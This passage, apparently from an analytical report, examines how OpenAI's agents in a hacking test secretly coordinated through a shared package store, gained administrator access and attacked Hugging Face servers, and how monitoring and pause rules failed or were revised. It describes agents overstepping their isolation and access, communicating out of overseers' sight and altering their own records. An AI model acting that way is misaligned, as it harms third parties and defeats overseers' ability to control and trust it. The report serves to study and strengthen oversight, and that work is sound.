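A monitor that counted unauthorised messages without grading their severity could also have missed the trend in training. OpenAI looked back at one training run of the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

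The reasoning traces would probably have given the clearest warning. When one agent found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Some agents refused to join and wrote that the attack was unethical. A person who read just one of these traces would have learned what was happening, whereas a count of agents shows only that something is happening.

### Three sightings, no lasting stop

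On 27 June, the responders worked out most of what was happening. They traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks like normal work for agents in a hacking test, which may have made the alert seem less alarming. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, and nothing in their task required them to communicate. Under a written rule against contact between agents, this behaviour would have counted as abnormal without any baseline.

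On 5 July, after heavy agent activity brought down the store, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, saved its contents, fixed the known weakness and built a replacement, which also cleared the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. Yet an internal team had seen message-board activity in May, and on-call staff had traced the scanning to the board eight days earlier.

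The new board appeared about 19 hours after the first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had started. The research model was in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI believes the training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Every copy of the model may therefore have already had a tendency to use them, which clearing the board could not remove.

For the same reason, a pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted its testing in July, repaired the store and restarted with the same model. Someone also needed to ask why isolated agents were talking to each other. The late-May sighting was probably the best opportunity, because there was still time to change the training.

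OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of agents resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. That may help to explain the July response, since a security team can fix a server vulnerability without being responsible for the behaviour of the agents that found it.

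### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that several of its safeguards were missing from these tests. It had switched off the filters against dangerous requests to measure the models' full hacking ability. It already had monitors that read reasoning traces, but it used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff and on many training runs, not on these tests.

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would presumably have flagged honest runs too and would not have helped staff find the bad ones.

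There is more relevant evidence for auto-review, another safeguard, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This reduction would prevent many attacks, but the finding does not show how well a monitor would detect the rest.

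OpenAI says that the trace monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable, since the new board had been active for two and a half days by then and the agents wrote openly about it. However, OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, had used knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective reviews, and doesn't give a false alarm rate. The estimate also covers only whether the team would have been alerted, not how staff would have responded, and they had already let a run continue after an alert on 27 June.

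### What the critics say

In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI treats a fundamental problem as a routine one, and complains that its technical report leaves out employees' reasoning. This omission is serious because unless we know why the on-call staff let the run continue, it is hard to tell whether they needed better information, clearer rules or more authority.

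The outside investigation could not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give a slightly longer official period, starting on 26 June, but say that almost all their data came from 7 July or later. Their scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The public account of the staff's decisions therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find the limits of the investigation even more worrying than the incident.

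Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond the people on call. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring of models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. If so, the company had decided before the incident not to slow down its tests for better monitoring.

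### New rules for monitoring and stopping agents

OpenAI has since changed what it monitors, who has to respond and how quickly it can stop a run. Its August rules require it to monitor reasoning traces whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers monitor the model's internal state and pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November, it covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

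The most important change is probably that staff are expected to pause activity by default after the most severe alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert is in the most severe class, they then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have applied to that run only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. The company is still developing its list of triggers, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents.

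Stopping a model is also faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November 2026, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Output also stops if the system fails.

Together, these targets allow about an hour between detection and a halt. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took 11.5 hours to go from the first disclosure of data to running commands on a Hugging Face server. On 19 July, a 30-minute limit from the alert would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

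The rule will work only if false alarms are reasonably rare. If the monitors page staff with ten false alarms a day and staff run out of time on one of them, the company will have an unnecessary pause every day. Staff would then feel pressure to dismiss alarms quickly or make the monitors less sensitive. An operator should therefore record how often staff dismiss alarms and have someone else recheck a sample of the dismissals.

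### What to do when an alarm sounds

The incident suggests that the response to an alarm about a population of agents should start with preserving the records, because repairs can destroy evidence. Clearing a message board, for example, can erase the evidence of who influenced whom. OpenAI saved the contents of the compromised store on 5 July before replacing it. But the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later received had no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the timing. The saved copy needs exact times and must be kept where the agents can't access it, especially since some agents in this incident had altered small parts of their own records.

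Staff should then look for the shared channel among the things that all the affected agents could both read and change. They should keep searching after they close it, because agents may open another. OpenAI's rebuilt store received three failed attempts to reach outside addresses less than 12 hours after it came online, and agents found a new way to leave messages two days later. A newly emptied store is easy to monitor because any unexpected entry stands out.

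Staff next need to estimate how far the behaviour has spread, including how many agents have used the channel, whether that number is growing and what those agents have in common, such as an unsolvable task. They should also identify the agents that others follow. In July, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

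The decision to pause or continue should follow a rule that the operator wrote before the alarm. For example, the rule could require a pause if supposedly isolated agents have exchanged messages and at least one has gained access it shouldn't have. The responders on 27 June apparently knew enough to apply such a rule, although it is easy to write a rule that fits a case whose outcome is already known. The time limit for the investigation should run from the alarm. If staff can't trace the channel or estimate the spread in time, they should pause the agents while they finish.

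A rule for restarting is just as important. Before resuming, the operator should be able to explain why the behaviour started, not just how the agents managed it. It should then run a small group of agents and check whether the behaviour returns. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days of repairing the store. A small trial might have missed the problem, because only a few agents discovered the channel independently. The operator should therefore increase the number of agents in stages and keep counting how many write to each shared place.
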